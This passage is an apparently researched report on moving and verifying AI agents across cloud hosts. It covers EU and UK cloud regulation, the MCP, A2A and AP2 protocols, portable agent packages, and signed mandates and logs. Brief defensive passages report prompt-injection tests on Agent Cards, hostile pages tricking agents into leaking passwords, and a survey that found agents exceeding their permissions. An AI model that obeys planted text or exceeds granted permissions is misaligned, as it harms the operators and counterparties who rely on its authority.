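Some laws make it easier for customers to change hosts. The EU Data Act's switching rules, which have applied since 12 September 2025, cover infrastructure, platforms and software sold as cloud services to customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. According to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers Selling* (2026), these rules will often cover AI delivered as a cloud service, although it is unsettled whether they cover some AI services.

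Article 25 requires contracts to let a customer start switching with at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can take its "exportable data", which include the inputs, outputs and metadata generated by its use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets.

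On that definition, the pump manufacturer has a good claim to the purchasing agent's prompts and tool results, but a weaker one to a memory index that the host built with a proprietary method. Article 30 requires providers of basic infrastructure to take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new service. Providers of platforms and software must offer open interfaces and machine-readable exports, but they have no comparable duty to help the agent work as well as before. Most ready-made agent services would probably fall under the weaker duty.

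From 12 January 2027, cloud providers may not charge for switching, including transferring data out of their systems. Until then they can recover their direct costs. Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January* points out that ordinary service fees and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early remain. Providers can also still charge customers that run two clouds in parallel for data transfers, at cost. The ban therefore helps a company that leaves a host more than one that wants a permanent backup.

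As an invented example, suppose a move would cost the manufacturer €100,000, of which €3,000 is for transferring data, €60,000 for rebuilding and testing connections, and €37,000 for running both systems during the change. The ban would save it the €3,000, or 3% of the total. TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* reports that OVHcloud thinks customers will still be held back by proprietary data formats, applications built around one provider's services, and staff trained on a single system. OVHcloud has a reason to call for stronger rules, because it wants customers to leave its larger rivals, but an agent's operator would meet the same obstacles.

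Enforcement is still being developed. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidance from the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, which gives providers 28 questions for checking their contracts. The ACM took comments until 6 November. In October the European Commission recommended non-binding contract clauses for switching providers.

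*Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in* (McCluggage, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that less than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. Some of those who stay may be satisfied, so it is unclear from this figure how many would leave if switching were easy.

### Competition inquiries in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The automatic test for gatekeeper status includes a threshold of 45 million monthly end users in the EU. That suits a social network better than a cloud, whose direct customers are mostly companies.

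In 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though they don't meet its thresholds (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). A third investigation covers whether the Act's duties work for cloud services.

The preliminary answer on AWS and Azure was yes. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission said that both services appear to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs. It also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in choosing a cloud, and that the two companies seemed to keep much of the new AI demand within their own ecosystems. If so, a company may choose its agent tools first and accept the host that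 comes with them.

The final decision has slipped past November 2026, the date expected in The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's tech*. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two unnamed people who expected the decision within weeks. It also reported that AWS and Azure would face new conditions as well as the DMA's existing ones. Neither cloud was a gatekeeper as of early December. Designation would give the companies six months to comply.

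Existing DMA duties limit how far a gatekeeper can favour its own products and require interoperability and data portability. These duties might help a competing control layer for agents get the access that AWS gives its own. But the new conditions are not public, and it is unclear how the existing duties would apply to agent services.

AWS argues that competition in Europe is healthy and that the new rules would overlap with others. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growth. Google has been gaining share worldwide, which supports Microsoft's complaint, but this growth does not show that AWS and Microsoft customers can leave easily.

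The UK has relied more on negotiation. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which finished in July 2025, recommended that the authority prioritise investigating AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", a designation that would let the CMA impose rules on them. The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritise those investigations. Macfarlanes, a law firm, reports that the CMA cited changes the two companies had since made to data-transfer fees and interoperability.

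In October 2026 the CMA reported that AWS and Microsoft had dropped data-transfer fees for customers who switch providers and had begun connecting their data centres with competitors', starting with Google's. They had also introduced AI tools that automate some of the technical work of switching. The CMA still saw barriers, and both companies agreed to work on how identity and access management, which controls who may do what, functions across clouds. This matters to the pump manufacturer because its agent's files are easier to move than the agent's identity, which 400 suppliers have approved.

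EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reports that the CMA asked developers to submit evidence on their use of identity management and Kubernetes by 3 December. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and could still open a formal cloud investigation.

A separate British case may matter more for agents. On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. According to Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026), the proposal covers the Copilot assistants, the identity service Entra and some functions of Agent 365, Microsoft's control layer. The CMA wants to examine whether rival AI providers can compete fairly with Copilot and whether Microsoft's bundling of security products limits choice.

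The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports Microsoft's reply that its products are open and work alongside those of competitors. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. Designation would not impose any particular remedy, so Microsoft would not have to open Agent 365 to competitors straight away.

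### One supplier in many territories

A large host can build a separate installation in each territory, so agents won't necessarily be spread across many hosts even if every country keeps them within its borders. For example, the manufacturer could run agents in Frankfurt, Mumbai and Virginia under one contract and meet the local storage rules in each place.

Territorial rules may even favour the largest hosts. Suppose a separate regional installation costs €50 million a year in duplicated staff and systems. A foreign host with €2 billion of sales in the region would spend 2.5% of that revenue on the installation, while one with €100 million would spend half. A local host would not need a second installation. Such rules could therefore drive out medium-sized foreign hosts, leaving the market to the global leaders and some local firms.

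Europe's experience fits this argument. The GDPR has applied since 2018, yet TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that the two American companies together hold 55% of the European cloud market, a figure it attributes to the European Commission. Nobody knows what their share would have been without the GDPR, but its limits on data transfers did not stop them from reaching 55%.

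Rules about ownership and compelled access are more likely to create separate hosts, because a company can't satisfy them just by opening another data centre. France's SecNumCloud certificate, which some public bodies require for sensitive data, limits each non-European shareholder to a 24% stake in the provider and all of them together to 39%, so a wholly owned AWS subsidiary can't qualify.

Even then, the technology may come from the same few companies. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, offers a SecNumCloud-certified service built on Google's technology. In China, local companies run the AWS and Azure regions. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several models that appear to be separate choices may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. The article is a narrative review and does not measure how common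 this is.

Whether such arrangements form a single network depends on what the technology supplier can do. If Google could stop agents at S3NS or change their permissions, it would have much of a host's power without owning the machines. Google has less control if S3NS holds the keys and can refuse Google's updates, though S3NS would struggle to keep the service secure for long without them.

Public purchasing can also encourage both fragmentation and consolidation. NORDIA Law reports that Norway's government has called dependence on a few large, mainly non-European providers a risk to national security. The government's draft budget for 2027 proposes 30 million kroner for more joint purchasing, including through a government marketplace for cloud services. Larger joint contracts could give more work to fewer suppliers, and NORDIA Law expects buyers to respond by demanding better exit terms.

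Storage rules alone seem unlikely to produce many suppliers. Strict ownership rules could for government and other sensitive work, though ordinary companies may have little reason to pay for the same protection. But law can divide records even where one company supplies every host. If the manufacturer ran agents in Frankfurt and Shanghai on the same supplier's technology, it might still be unable to bring the full Shanghai log to Germany. To check the Shanghai agent's work from its head office, it would need evidence that could leave China without the log.

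## Shared protocols and portable agent packages

Contracts and national laws can keep the pump manufacturer's agent and its suppliers' agents on different machines, but the agents can still do business if they exchange messages that both sides understand. To move its purchasing agent off cloud A, the manufacturer would have to get it working on another host, with its instructions, tools and permissions in order. People call both connecting and moving agents "interoperability". Open protocols for connecting agents already carry some real traffic, while the formats for moving them are mostly prototypes.

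### One order through three protocols

The order for 10,000 bearings needs connections to the manufacturer's own systems, the supplier's agent and the companies that move the money. A different open protocol covers each connection.

The purchasing agent first checks stock using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The stock database sits behind an MCP server, a program that gives agents access to the database in a standard form. The agent's runtime requests a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, and adds the list to the model's prompt. When the model requests the number of bearings left, the runtime sends the request to the server and passes back the answer. Another runtime could use the same server, so the manufacturer could change agents without rebuilding the connection.

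MCP servers have also become easier to host. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, a remote server used to need a shared record of each session and a way to keep sending a client back to the same machine. Since the July 2026 version, any copy of the server can answer any request, as with an ordinary website.

Stock is low, so the agent contacts the supplier through Agent2Agent (A2A). It fetches the sales agent's Agent Card, a file that describes the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes the next steps. The purchasing agent may check the card's signature, chooses a connection method that both sides support, and sends its request as a message. A "task" then records how far the work has got, and an "artifact" holds the result, in this case the supplier's offer. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A does not describe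 what the other company's agent does internally. The supplier can therefore keep its price calculation private.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the authority to buy and pay. Its examples are mostly about shopping, but an order for bearings could follow the same path. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a manager approve limits in advance on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model. The manager signs two open mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for what it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. The order then goes through five steps:

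1. The supplier signs its final offer and sends it to the purchasing agent.
2. The agent signs two closed mandates, to buy exactly this offer and to pay for it. Both contain a hash of the offer, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the text.
3. The company that holds the manufacturer's payment details checks the payment mandate against the manager's limits and releases a payment credential.
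4. The supplier checks the fingerprint and the purchase limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential fits this order.
5. The supplier and the processor send back signed receipts.

The manager has to choose which mandate each limit goes in. A supplier that saw the €12 ceiling on one order could ask for €12 on the next. The ceiling therefore belongs in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, and not in the purchase mandate, which the supplier checks.

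AP2 doesn't prescribe what the supplier's offer contains, so the signatures wouldn't prevent a dispute over what "deadline" means. The two companies would have to define the word in a contract or a separate commerce protocol.

### Who governs the protocols

Anthropic created MCP and Google created the other two. Both companies have since given their protocols to industry bodies.

| Protocol | What it connects | Current version | Governing body |
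|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent and its tools | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| A2A | Two agents | 1.0, March 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| AP2 | A buyer's agent, a seller and payment companies | 0.2, April 2026 | FIDO Alliance |

The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over A2A in August 2026. IBM had merged its own agent protocol into A2A a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, who would not stay together behind a protocol that one of them controlled. The FIDO Alliance, which took on AP2, is the association behind passkeys, a replacement for passwords.

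Neutral governance makes it harder for one company to change a protocol to suit its own products, but it does not let the governing body decide where agents run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all support A2A in their agent platforms, so a customer can adopt the open protocol without leaving the largest hosts.

### Supporters and actual use

In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 organisations supporting A2A. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported over 100 technology companies in the same month. Neither number measures how many agents use the protocol, because a company can support it without using it.

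In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Their method could not find agents inside company networks, or agents whose addresses business partners share privately, as the bearing supplier probably would. The count is therefore a poor guide to A2A's total use, but it suggests that very few companies are inviting strangers' agents to contact theirs.

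According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei already uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect in this way. These connections could involve a great many users, though the foundation gives no traffic figures. They also show that a company can use an open protocol within a platform whose rules it sets.

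The evidence for MCP is much stronger. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the kits developers use to build with MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of developers, since automated systems often fetch the same kit each time they rebuild a program. A better sign is that Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers, which Anthropic says millions of people use every day.

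Most published servers probably see little of this activity. Publishing an MCP server seems much easier than finding people who want it. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a similar number of instances detectable on the internet, but its tests in July confirmed only 640 as production servers. Of those, 41.6% had disappeared by the next round of testing, within three days. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes an older collection of about 14,000 servers and only 300 clients.

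Payments by agents are still at the demonstration stage. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee on a consumer's advance instructions, and a pilot in Singapore in which a business's agent bought digital services. The coffee purchase used Verifiable Intent, a framework that records what a customer authorised. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that Verifiable Intent fits well with AP2 but does not depend on it. The coffee purchase is therefore not clear evidence that AP2 is in use.

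### What a portable package contains

None of these protocols would let the manufacturer move its purchasing agent to another host. To do that, it would need a description of the agent that another runtime could read and execute.

*WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) presents a package format built for this purpose. A package contains a workflow, written instructions for the model, the form of the inputs and results, and a list of what the agent needs. For the purchasing agent, that list might include a tool that reads stock levels and a model that can return structured data. The publisher signs the package so that anyone can detect later changes. The package contains no executable code, such as Python or shell scripts.

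| Part of the agent | In the package? | What the operator has to do after a move |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and workflow | Yes | Find a runtime that can read the format |
| Declared requirements | Yes | Choose a model and tools that meet them |
| Passwords and permissions | No | Grant them again |
| Memory and past orders | No | Transfer them separately, if the old host releases them |
| Reputation and suppliers' approvals | No | Persuade suppliers to accept the agent in its new place |
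| The model's behaviour | No | Test the agent with whatever model it now uses |

Fenoglio and colleagues leave passwords and permissions out of the package. Anyone can read a package, so a password inside would not stay secret. A downloaded agent also shouldn't be able to give itself access to the user's data. A package may declare that it needs to search for flights, for example, but the user decides whether to allow this and through which service.

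The receiving runtime first checks the package's signature and contents without running any of the workflow. The user then chooses a model, grants permissions and sets a budget. The runtime locks these choices into a plan and checks them again just before it starts the workflow. If someone has since replaced the package or withdrawn a permission, the runtime does not run the workflow.

### The WebAgents experiment

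Fenoglio and colleagues tested three packages. One planned a 25-minute meeting, one reviewed research literature, and one searched for flights on the website of an invented airline. They ran each package with two models, Qwen3-30B on a local machine and GPT-5.6 Luna through OpenAI's interface. All six runs finished, and each package was identical in both of its runs.

The literature review took about 25 minutes with the local model and 7 minutes with OpenAI's. Each combination ran only once, and the experiment did not compare the quality of the reviews. It shows that a package can work with more than one model, but not that it will work equally well with each.

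In a separate test, the researchers tried to break the runtime's rules, for example by altering packages, using expired permissions, substituting models and exceeding budgets. The runtime blocked all 716 violations and accepted all 295 harmless comparison cases. When the researchers switched off the checks on outputs, it caught only 17.9% of the cases involving faulty outputs or stored state.

A perfect score in this test doesn't mean the system is secure. The researchers derived the 716 cases from 61 templates, so many were variations on the same violation. They used only two of the three packages and replaced the models and outside services with simulations. They also assumed that the runtime could be trusted. A malicious instruction could still lead an agent to misuse a permission that the user had properly granted, for instance by ordering the wrong bearings with an approved ordering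 tool.

Every run used the same runtime, built on OpenClaw, so the experiment showed that a package could change models but not that an agent could move from one runtime to another. The manufacturer would need to switch runtimes to leave cloud A's agent service for a competitor's. Fenoglio and colleagues list tests on independently built runtimes as future work. They also mention the Open Agent Specification, a different format with adapters that run one description of an agent in several frameworks. If several such formats compete, the manufacturer might choose one that its new host can't read.

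The tools that agents use already move more easily. Kraishan found that 4.2% of the MCP servers with more than one published version had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. MCP did not alert clients that had already installed these servers to the change. This is convenient for a server's owner, but the purchasing agent could send stock data to a company that the manufacturer has never checked.

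### Whether agents can open closed platforms

Protocols and packages both need cooperation from the company on the other side. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that agents can do without much of that cooperation. It gives three reasons why online services stay closed: connecting two systems is expensive, a dominant service gains from locking in its users, and terms of service often forbid automated access.

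Agents reduce the cost of connecting services because a language model can compare two data formats, match their fields and write the code to convert one into the other. Agents also weaken the dominant service's position because they can use a website as a person would. A company can refuse to offer a programming interface, but it still has to give its customers a usable interface. Marro and Torr conclude that agents make connections between services much cheaper and "effectively unavoidable". In the two-host model, this would raise compatibility without the leading host's consent and so make the market less likely to tip.

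They cite WebArena, a test of how well agents complete tasks on websites, to show how fast agents are improving. The best reported score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, against 78.24% for people. This is good evidence that agents can use ordinary websites, but weaker evidence about closed platforms, because WebArena's sites are copies built for research and don't block agents.

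Security is a serious objection to letting agents move freely between services. A hostile web page can trick an agent into revealing a password, and fewer people are watching when software does the work. Marro and Torr reply that agents should carry signed permissions, that separate software should check each action against them, and that another system should be able to stop the agent or reverse its actions. They admit that the checks must be fast and must not keep interrupting the user with false alarms.

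Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' work on Agent Cards suggests that relying on screening the text agents read would be unwise. They planted manipulative text in real cards and asked language models to find it. The best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a second, artificial set of attacks, detection rates across nine models ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. An attacker can publish new cards at almost no cost, so even a 3% chance of getting through may be worth taking. Limits on what the agent can do, such as a spending cap outside the model's control, would still apply after an attack had manipulated the model.

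Website owners can also ban agents or make their work harder. Cloudflare, for instance, sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of nonsense pages. Marro and Torr think owners resort to blanket bans partly because they have no standard way to specify which actions an agent may take and how often. They propose creating one, and accept that agents should pay the same fees and respect the same limits as other software. They argue against waiting for laws that force platforms to open, because legislation is slow and agents can help users in the meantime.

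This would satisfy a shop that worries about overloaded servers or fraud, but not Amazon, which blocks Meta's Muse partly because it wants customers to see its personalised pages. Perplexity succeeded in the appeals court because of narrow facts about where its software ran. So "unavoidable" is too strong. An agent may be able to operate any website that a person can, but the owner can still detect it, block it or sue its maker.

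Some companies are instead trying to agree on terms. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes the planned Personal Agent Protocol, whose partners include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Customers would decide what access to give an agent, and each business would decide whether the agent had to use its web pages, a programming interface or the business's own agent. Such a protocol might open more services to agents, though businesses could also use it to tighten their terms of access.

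Another objection is technical debt, the future work that a quick solution creates. Every prompt and conversion rule that an agent writes has to be maintained, and a small change to a website can break it. Marro and Torr suggest shared, tested templates for common connections and machine-readable notices of changes, and they hope that agents will eventually repair the connections themselves.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent uses 400 suppliers' websites, and each changes twice a year, breaking the connection each time. If the agent repaired 95% of the 800 breakages, staff would still have 40 to fix, which is far less work than maintaining 400 connections by hand. A connection that keeps running but puts the wrong number in the quantity field is worse, because nobody knows it needs fixing.

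Marro and Torr also concede that lock-in could move to the agents themselves. If one vendor's agent handled all the manufacturer's translations, the manufacturer would depend less on each supplier's system and much more on that vendor. They recommend open-source models and runtimes as the best protection. A company could then keep its connections if it fell out with its vendor, as long as it had the staff to maintain them.

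### E-mail, payment cards and containers

Three older technologies show how hosting and control can develop around a common standard. E-mail has had an open protocol since 1982, and anyone may run a mail server. Many organisations do, but Google said in 2018 that Gmail alone had 1.5 billion users, and that size lets Google set conditions for other senders. In February 2024 it began requiring anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them and keep reported spam below 0.3%. A company can still run its own server, but it has to follow Gmail's rules to reach customers there.

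Payment cards involve a great many banks but very few networks. Visa reported almost 14,500 financial institutions as clients in its 2024 annual report. Britain's payments regulator has found that Visa and Mastercard account for about 95% of transactions on British-issued cards. The banks hold the accounts and lend the money, while the networks decide who may take part and on what terms. Agents could follow the same pattern if thousands of companies ran them on their own hosts but needed approval from one or two bodies to trade.

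Software containers are the closest precedent for agent packages, since they were built to run on different machines. Docker and other companies set up a body in 2015 to maintain a common container format, and all the large clouds can run containers that follow it. Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had roughly half of the cloud infrastructure market in 2017 and 61% in the third quarter of 2026. A company can copy a container to another cloud fairly easily, but it also has to replace the databases, identity services and billing around it.

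These histories show that a common standard does not by itself disperse hosting. They do not show that common standards cause concentration, because three well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, and the clouds might have become even more concentrated without a shared container format.

MCP may already be an example. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 remote MCP servers listed in two public registries and succeeded with 76. Of these, 65 had addresses on Cloudflare's network, which gives a concentration index of about 7,360 on the scale used above for clouds.

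The sample exaggerates the concentration, because 56 of its 76 servers came from Smithery, a company that hosts the servers it lists. But only 11 of the 76 were outside Cloudflare's network, so at least 9 of the 20 from the official registry were on it. Cloudflare also carries traffic for many websites hosted elsewhere, so these addresses don't prove that it hosts the servers. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, and the pattern may have changed since. Still, a failure at Cloudflare could have cut agents off from most of the tools in this sample, even though MCP lets anyone run a server anywhere.

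## Evidence that another organisation can check

A shared protocol lets the pump manufacturer's agent order bearings from a supplier on another cloud, but each company still keeps its own record of the deal. If the records disagree, neither company has much reason to believe the other's. Portable verification would give both companies evidence they could check for themselves.

### The argument for portable verification

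The argument has three premises:

1. An agent's task often crosses several hosts.
2. The relying party controls few of those hosts, and often none.
3. A host's own log is testimony from a party with an interest in the outcome.

If all three are true, the relying party needs evidence that it can check without taking the host's word.

The premise that tasks cross hosts is the weakest today, because most company agents probably work under one organisation's authority. An agent that only sorts its own company's invoices may have no outside relying party. But some agents do trade with strangers. *From Specification to Deployment* (Kroehl, 2026) cites launch figures from the marketplace Agent.market, where 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million without any shared way of checking one another. The figures come from the platform itself, and the bots may have far fewer than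 69,000 owners.

These figures also count against the argument. The average transaction was worth about 30 cents, and people evidently let their agents trade without portable evidence when a bad deal costs so little. A supplier has more reason to ask for proof before it starts production on a €110,000 order for 10,000 bearings at €11 each.

The premise about control is sound for most trade between companies. The supplier, for example, has no access to cloud A.

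The premise about testimony is true, but an interested party can still keep an honest log. Cloud A has no stake in who pays for late bearings, so its log would be fairly good evidence between the manufacturer and the supplier. If the bearings were late because cloud A lost the order during an outage, cloud A might owe compensation, and its log would then be evidence from an interested party. The manufacturer has an interest in nearly every dispute about its agent, and it can usually edit what its own runtime records.

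### Whether contracts and audits are enough

Companies relied on one another's records long before agents existed, and for many of them a contract and an established business relationship are still enough. The manufacturer's contract can require the supplier to keep its logs for two years, open them to an auditor and pay for late deliveries. A supplier that has sold to the manufacturer for a decade also risks losing a good customer if it lies.

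Auditing works less well for small disputes and new suppliers. If an audit costs €5,000, nobody will order one over a €2,000 loss, and auditing all 400 suppliers once a year would cost €2 million. An audit also comes too late to tell the supplier whether the purchasing agent has authority to place today's order. The supplier has reason to ask, because 53% of organisations in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had seen agents exceed their permissions at least occasionally (cited in Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026, *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*).

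An auditor would also need an earlier copy of the supplier's log to notice that the supplier had edited it a month before the audit. Portable evidence could provide that copy, which would make the contract easier to enforce. The contract would still be needed, because proof that the supplier promised delivery by 1 March does not make anyone pay for the delay.

### Whether one network could verify everything

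If cloud A hosted both agents, its operator could compare their logs and confirm to each company that the other's agent had the necessary authority. This would settle most disputes between the operator's customers cheaply, since the operator would usually be neutral.

It would not settle a complaint against cloud A. A host that holds both logs can alter both so that they still match, and no other host would have a copy to compare. The payment company, the tax office and a court would also have to rely on cloud A's account of what happened. One network would leave fewer hosts to check, but a false record from the remaining host could do more harm.

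A single network is attractive mainly because it needs few technical connections, and a common format for evidence achieves most of the same reduction. Suppose agents run on 12 hosts, and 40 organisations want to check evidence from all of them. If every host uses its own format, they need 12 × 40 = 480 connections. With a common format, each host and each organisation connects to it once, which takes 12 + 40 = 52 connections, compared with 40 for a single network.

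The saving depends on adoption. If only six hosts adopted the common format, the total would be 286, with 240 links to the other six hosts and 46 connections to the format. Even with a common format, each checker would still have to decide whose signatures to accept.

### Identity that survives a change of host

Most of these proofs use digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The private key produces a signature for one exact message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes a single digit of the order, the check fails.

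To prove its identity, the purchasing agent needs an identifier linked to a public key. The supplier sends the agent a new random number, the agent signs it, and the supplier checks the signature. The random number stops an impostor from reusing one of the agent's earlier signatures.

Suppose the manufacturer moves its agent from cloud A to another host. The manufacturer creates a new key there, signs a notice that links the new key to the old identifier, and retires the key it used on cloud A. Each of the 400 suppliers could then automatically check the notice against the manufacturer's own public key and keep its existing approval.

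The supplier may also need to check a signature made before the move. Alshammari and Bahsi therefore recommend giving every new key its own label and keeping the old public key, the dates it was valid and a signed record of the change.

Deciding what counts as the same agent is harder. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed identity card that covers an agent's developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. Someone who stole the operator's login could not use it to pass off different code as the approved agent. But the agent's identifier depends partly on its code and its deployment context, which includes the region, so a software update or a move to another cloud might create a new identifier. The paper explains how an agent keeps its identity when its key changes, but not how it would do so after an update or a move.

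Kroehl instead uses decentralised identifiers, a standard from the web standards body W3C, which do not depend on where the agent runs. These identifiers suit suppliers' approvals better. The manufacturer could keep one stable identifier for its agent and issue separate, shorter-lived statements about the agent's code. Those statements would not prove which software was running, because that requires evidence from the machine itself.

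### Authority that can only shrink

An identifier shows that the agent belongs to the manufacturer, but the supplier also wants to know what the agent may buy. Suppose the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent spend €50,000 in March. The purchasing agent passes part of this authority to a second agent that buys only bearings.

| Mandate | Signed by | Given to | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
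| A | The manufacturer | The purchasing agent | Bearings and seals, up to €50,000, until 31 March |
| B | The purchasing agent | The bearings agent | Bearings only, up to €5,000, until 15 March |

The bearings agent sends the supplier a signed order for €4,800 with both mandates attached. The supplier checks that the manufacturer signed mandate A and that the agent named in A signed mandate B. It then checks that mandate B contains the hash of mandate A, and that B allows nothing that A does not. Finally, it checks that the agent named in B signed the order and that the order is within B's limits.

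If the bearings agent changed its limit to €60,000, the signature on mandate B would no longer match. If the purchasing agent itself had signed a €60,000 mandate, the signature would be valid, but the supplier would reject the mandate because it exceeds the €50,000 in mandate A. In Zou and colleagues' notation, the rule is

S(child) ⊆ S(parent),

where S is the set of things an agent may do. A child's authority also expires no later than its parent's.

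InterSAGE does not allow delegation from one customer organisation to another, so the manufacturer could not pass part of its authority to a freight company's agent. MolTrust, the system that Kroehl describes, allows delegation chains of up to eight levels. It forbids anything that a mandate does not expressly allow and requires every mandate to have an expiry date.

In Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype, every value in a child's mandate must also appear, unchanged, in the parent's. A child's mandate can therefore omit a permission, but it cannot reduce an amount from €50,000 to €5,000. The prototype would need a rule for comparing amounts to handle this purchase.

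A more serious problem is that several small mandates can add up to more than the original. If the purchasing agent gave 11 agents mandates of €5,000 each, every mandate would pass the supplier's check, but together the agents could spend €55,000. A supplier that sees only one chain can't detect this. The manufacturer or its payment company would have to keep a running total. Kroehl lists monitoring of cumulative exposure among the features MolTrust has yet to build.

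The supplier also learns the manufacturer's March budget from mandate A, which could weaken the manufacturer's bargaining position. Zou and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs later, so that the agent could prove its limit covers the order without revealing the limit.

### Records in an append-only log

After the order, both companies want a record that neither can change without the other noticing. Signing every log entry would not stop the manufacturer from deleting an entry or replacing it with another signed version. An append-only log makes such changes detectable by tying each entry to all the others.

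The log software hashes every entry. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. The log's operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time to produce a checkpoint. Changing any entry would change the root, so it would no longer match the one in the checkpoint.

A log with 1,048,576 entries takes 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. To prove that the log contains the bearings order, the manufacturer gives the supplier the order, its position in the log and the neighbouring hash from each round. The supplier combines them in sequence and compares the result with the signed root. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes

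20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

A list of every entry's hash would take about 33.5 million bytes. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The supplier never sees the manufacturer's dealings with anyone else.

Another short proof shows that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one. If the manufacturer deleted the March order in April, it could not produce this proof for the two months' checkpoints. This check requires someone to have kept the March checkpoint. The manufacturer might also keep two logs and show one to the supplier and the other to an auditor. A witness, an outside body that signs the checkpoints it has seen, can make this harder if it compares those checkpoints and is independent of the manufacturer.

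Zou and colleagues use a simpler structure in which every signed entry contains the hash of the one before it. Changing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. But to connect an order in the middle of a million-entry chain to the latest entry, an outsider would have to work through about half a million entries.

### Checking an evidence bundle offline

Alshammari and Bahsi put these proofs for each message into one file, called an evidence bundle. A reviewer can check the file years later without contacting the sender, the receiver or the log. Their example is a medical case with four messages: a doctor refers a patient, a consultant orders an MRI scan, a laboratory returns the result, and someone submits a claim to the insurer.

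The design assumes an attacker who may manipulate evidence by removing part of a bundle, altering a log, forging a mandate, or inserting valid evidence from another case. It does not protect against stolen signing keys, collusion among everyone who produces the evidence, or attacks that trick the language model into a bad decision.

Each kind of evidence supports a limited claim.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not establish |
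|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | Who wrote the message | That anyone logged or received it |
| Log proof and signed checkpoint | The log contains the message | That the receiver got it or acted on it |
| Receiver's signed receipt | The receiver says it admitted the message for processing | That anyone carried out the request |
| Witness's signature | The witness endorsed this checkpoint | That the log showed everyone the same version |
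| Extension proof | A later checkpoint extends an earlier one | That no other version of the log exists |
| Checkpoint history | This checkpoint appears in an intact history | That the receiver got the message |
| Delegation chain | The sender had authority to act | That it completed the task |

The reviewer chooses a policy that specifies which checks a bundle must pass for the software to accept it. Acceptance supports only the claims those checks cover. A bundle accepted without a delegation check, for example, is no evidence that the agent had authority. Companies therefore need to agree on the policy before a dispute, or one side could choose a lenient one afterwards. The prototype can record the policy settings in force when it creates a bundle, but it does not compare them with the policy the reviewer chooses.

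#### Attempts to fool the verifier

Alshammari and Bahsi tested whether the verifier would reject bad evidence, and they repaired the software between some of the tests.

| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
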